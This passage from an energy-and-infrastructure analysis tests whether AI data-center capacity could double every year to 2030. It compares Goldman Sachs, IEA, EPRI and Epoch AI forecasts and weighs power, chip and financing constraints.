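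The timing could still be a problem. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 50 GW of new US data centers by the end of 2027, most of them presumably for AI. At the 70 percent utilization it assumes, US data centers would draw 35 GW more than in 2025. That is about two-thirds of the low total, needed three years early. If the low figures are right, many of the new data centers will open later than Goldman Sachs expects, even though its forecast already allows for delays.

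### What would doubling every year require?

If the world's AI data centers doubled in capacity every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, they would reach 960 GW by the end of 2030, close to the peak capacity of the entire US power system.

The last doubling alone would add 480 GW in one year and cost more than $14 trillion at $30 billion per gigawatt. Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* puts spending by the 14 largest listed data-center operators at close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little less than $450 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of spending on computing, data centers and power from 2026 to 2031, which would buy roughly 250 GW at $30 billion per gigawatt, or 150 GW at $50 billion.

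No leading forecast comes close to annual doubling. The table converts each one into a yearly growth rate.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 compared with 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity used by all data centers, worldwide | 2 times | 15% |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Power demand of all data centers, worldwide | 2.7 times | 22% |
| IEA | Electricity used by AI-focused data centers, worldwide | 3 times | 25% |
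| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI capacity in the United States | 10 times | 58% |
| Annual doubling | AI capacity worldwide | 32 times | 100% |

The forecasts for all data centers understate growth in AI because they include ordinary servers, which are growing slowly. But even the IEA's AI forecast implies a sharp slowdown. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent in 2025. If it grew 50 percent again in both 2026 and 2027, it could grow only 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 without exceeding the IEA's forecast.

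Two Goldman Sachs forecasts imply a similar slowdown. One has US demand growing 46 percent a year through 2027, from 31 to 66 GW. The other, for worldwide demand, gives the US just over 60 percent of the growth to 2030. Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* gives the US 44 percent of world capacity. If the US had the same share of demand in 2025, its demand would reach about 103 GW in 2030, and growth after 2027 would average only 16 percent a year. Different teams at the bank produced the two forecasts, so the slowdown may partly reflect different assumptions.

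Forecasters may simply be cautious. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs' *GS SUSTAIN* (2026) raised its forecast of growth in data-center power demand between 2023 and 2030 from 175 to 220 percent, which lifts the implied annual rate from about 16 to 18 percent.

### Would power, chips or money cause the slowdown?

The forecasters give different reasons for slower growth. Goldman's investment bankers call power the biggest risk to the spending. The IEA cites power equipment, chips and slow approvals, as well as the falling electricity use of each AI task. EPRI and Epoch AI made separate estimates of future capacity from chip deliveries, company spending and data-center plans, and got broadly similar results. They forecast growth well below annual doubling without assuming that electricity runs out. EPRI also warns that at some point larger models may not earn enough to justify their cost.

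Data centers worldwide can probably get 55 to 155 GW of firm capacity from gas turbines over five years. Adding the other US sources in the table and the 30 GW already in place gives about 120 to 290 GW by the end of 2030 to compare with these forecasts.

If AI capacity triples, as electricity use does in the IEA's forecast, it will reach 90 GW, which even the low total would cover. Weak demand, expensive chips or a lack of money would then be a more likely cause of the slowdown than a worldwide power shortage. Growth at EPRI's 58 percent a year would bring the world's AI capacity to about 300 GW, slightly above the high total. If capacity doubled every year, it would pass the low total at the end of 2027 and the high one by spring 2029, even if all the new supply arrived early.

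These totals leave out solar farms and spare grid capacity outside the United States, which could be very large. Goldman Sachs expects China alone to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what it expects all the world's data centers to need. Present export controls prevent US companies from using most of that capacity for their best chips. If those controls ended, annual doubling could continue for perhaps another year before power ran short.

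If chips keep getting about 40 percent more efficient each year, compute will grow faster than power in every case. Compute would grow 1.75-fold a year if power grew 25 percent a year, 2.2-fold if power grew 58 percent, and 2.8-fold if power doubled.
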